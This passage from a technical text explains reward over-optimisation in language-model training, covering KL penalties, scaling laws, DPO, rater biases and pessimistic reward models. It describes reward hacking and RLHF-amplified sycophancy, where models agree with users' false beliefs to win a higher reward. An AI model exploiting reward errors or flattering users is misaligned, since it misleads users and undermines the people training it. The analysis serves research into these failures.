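*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the penalty with an example. A reference model gives three answers to a prompt with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

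| | First answer | Second answer | Rare answer | Learned reward | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.1 |

Some optimisation helps because the reward correctly ranks the two common answers. With a weaker penalty, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls below its starting point. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

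The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference model limits how good the policy can become, while relaxing the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

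### Why imitation would not solve it

A return-conditioned model also reweights the behaviour in its training data, but by how often each action led to the requested return. In the three-answer example, a model trained on the reference model's answers and asked for a return of 0.64 would give the rare answer every time, because no other answer had a return that high.

Summing rewards over whole recordings protected the Decision Transformer in the four-path example. A chatbot's reward model already scores whole answers, so summing does not offer the same protection. Conditioning on an inflated score does not correct it, and DTR has the same weakness.

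Imitation limits the search. A set of 30 recorded answers would omit the rare one about 55% of the time, leaving a model trained only on that set with no example of it. A model that writes thousands of new answers during training will almost certainly produce it.

### How over-optimisation grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model supplied the labels and later scored the results. The team trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised against them using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods eventually lowered the gold score. With best-of-100 sampling in the three-answer example, the rare answer appears at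 least once 87% of the time and is returned whenever it appears.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy model and its dataset. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. According to the formula, a model that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best KL divergence has lost everything it gained.

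The researchers report in their online summary that, in their experiments, a KL penalty affected how far training went but did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. The proxy score keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, among other tests.

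More labels allow more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an attainable gain of the order of

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

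A test of the dependence on $M$ used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and the best gold scores followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. But these labels were noisy versions of the gold model's own preferences, so the experiment did not test the effect of a bias that all annotators share.

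Over-optimisation also occurs without a Bradley–Terry reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied language models trained on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Labeling the model's new answers can slow the process, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

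### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the fully offline case. The model trains on the rated pairs alone, without writing new answers or using a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, started from the best policy for the KL-penalised objective and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + c(x).$$

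The constant $c(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

This resembles Contrastive Preference Learning but measures each log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss constrains the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not their sum. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1%. The two trained models below have the same loss, about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$, because both make the preferred answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one.

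| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| One trained model | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Another trained model | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The last model has made the preferred answer ten times less likely and moved the lost probability to answers that nobody rated. The loss for this pair allows this, so whether it happens depends on how the network generalises.

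Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods also over-optimise. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these preferences, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Removing the reward model therefore does not remove the errors, which is also true of the control methods that do not use one.

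Researchers disagree about how closely DPO should keep a model to its reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) warns that methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, need extra safeguards, because demanding too wide a margin between the two answers leads to over-optimisation. Wang and Ge consider DPO's constraint too conservative when the recorded answers are mediocre. They require only that the model stay within the support of the data, much as Xu and Singh did for robots. In tests on replies to hotel reviews, human judges preferred their method's replies overall 71.8% of the time. However, the method also adds missing facts to the prompts and orders the training pairs by difficulty, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the looser constraint.

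### What the raters favour

The bias toward speed in earlier examples was hypothetical, but several biases in chatbot ratings are well documented. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset that many open reward models use. Annotators chose an answer 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in the pair formatted as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one containing jargon.

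Such figures don't prove a bias, because answers with lists may also be better in other ways. The team therefore had a language model rewrite answers to add a single feature, then had people and reward models choose between the versions. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On lists, they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so people evidently like lists too. On jargon and vague claims, they disagreed more than half the time. A method that only corrects errors in fitting the labels might make reward models overrate jargon less, but they would still favor lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks, bold text and paragraph breaks to the features that can raise a score.

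Flattery is more serious because it can reinforce false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed received a higher average reward. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the language model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

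Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on a prompt exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. A simple majority is not enough. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

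$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09,$$

so the reward slightly favours correction.

The KL penalty gives little protection against a bias that the reference model already shows. If that model flatters users half the time, and flattery raises the reward by $2\beta$, the trained model flatters them 88% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.33, about the same as for the beneficial shift in the three-answer example. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement with false beliefs just enough to keep such agreement at the reference model's level. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement.

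AI labellers can also produce biased labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled answers according to a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The reward fitted to those labels still favoured sycophancy until the researchers added an explicit penalty.

Penalties of this kind can reduce one bias but create other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length and ran each setting four times. As the penalty increased, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, both stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. Anyone measuring only length would have judged this run a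 success. The team also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out similar side effects.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the labels by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer contained a deliberately exaggerated feature, such as jargon. Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness, but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. The method still requires someone to decide which features deserve no credit.

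### A pessimistic reward model

The max-min pessimism of FREEHAND and APPO has a counterpart for language models. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model itself, so that the policy can then maximise the reward without a KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

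$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{ref}) + \beta L(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best-of-$n$ policy for the current reward $r$, $V_r$ is a policy's average reward under $r$, and $L(r)$ is the loss on the preference labels. In each round, the language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest score. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to the score of the reference model's answer, while the label loss keeps the reward consistent with the human choices. The label loss doesn't prevent training from lowering an inflated score for an unrated answer, because no label supports that score.

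Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, using models with a billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the summary from the PPO-trained model, with that model's KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
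| Ordinary reward | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic reward | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward produced a very poor model, while the pessimistic reward produced the best of the four. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the best model scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary method with its usual penalty, so PET looks more like an alternative to the KL penalty than a clear improvement on it. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and DPO scored 95.0. A classifier supplied both the labels and the final score for that task.

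The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the most striking result. It applies to best-of-$n$ policies, and with 64 samples these have a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that generates the samples. The PPO policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference model. Like the earlier guarantees, this one also assumes unbiased labels. If annotators prefer lists, the label loss penalizes lowering the score for lists. Using a language model as judge adds further doubt, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges also overrate long and vague answers.

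### The two settings compared

| | Offline control | Language model with a reward model | Language model with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Up to about 1,000 steps, each with a learned reward | Many tokens, but usually one score per answer | Many tokens, but one comparison per pair of answers |
| Recurring states | Common, at least approximately | None if the state is the whole text | None if the state is the whole text |
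| New samples in training | None | Many, scored by the reward model | None |
| Main regulariser | Pessimistic values or imitation of recorded actions | KL penalty | Reference model within the loss |
| Typical bias | Annotators' criteria differ from the benchmark reward | Lists, length and flattery | Lists, length and flattery |
| Typical failure | A bad stitch through an overestimated recorded step | An overrated answer unlike those people rated | Probability moves to answers nobody rated |
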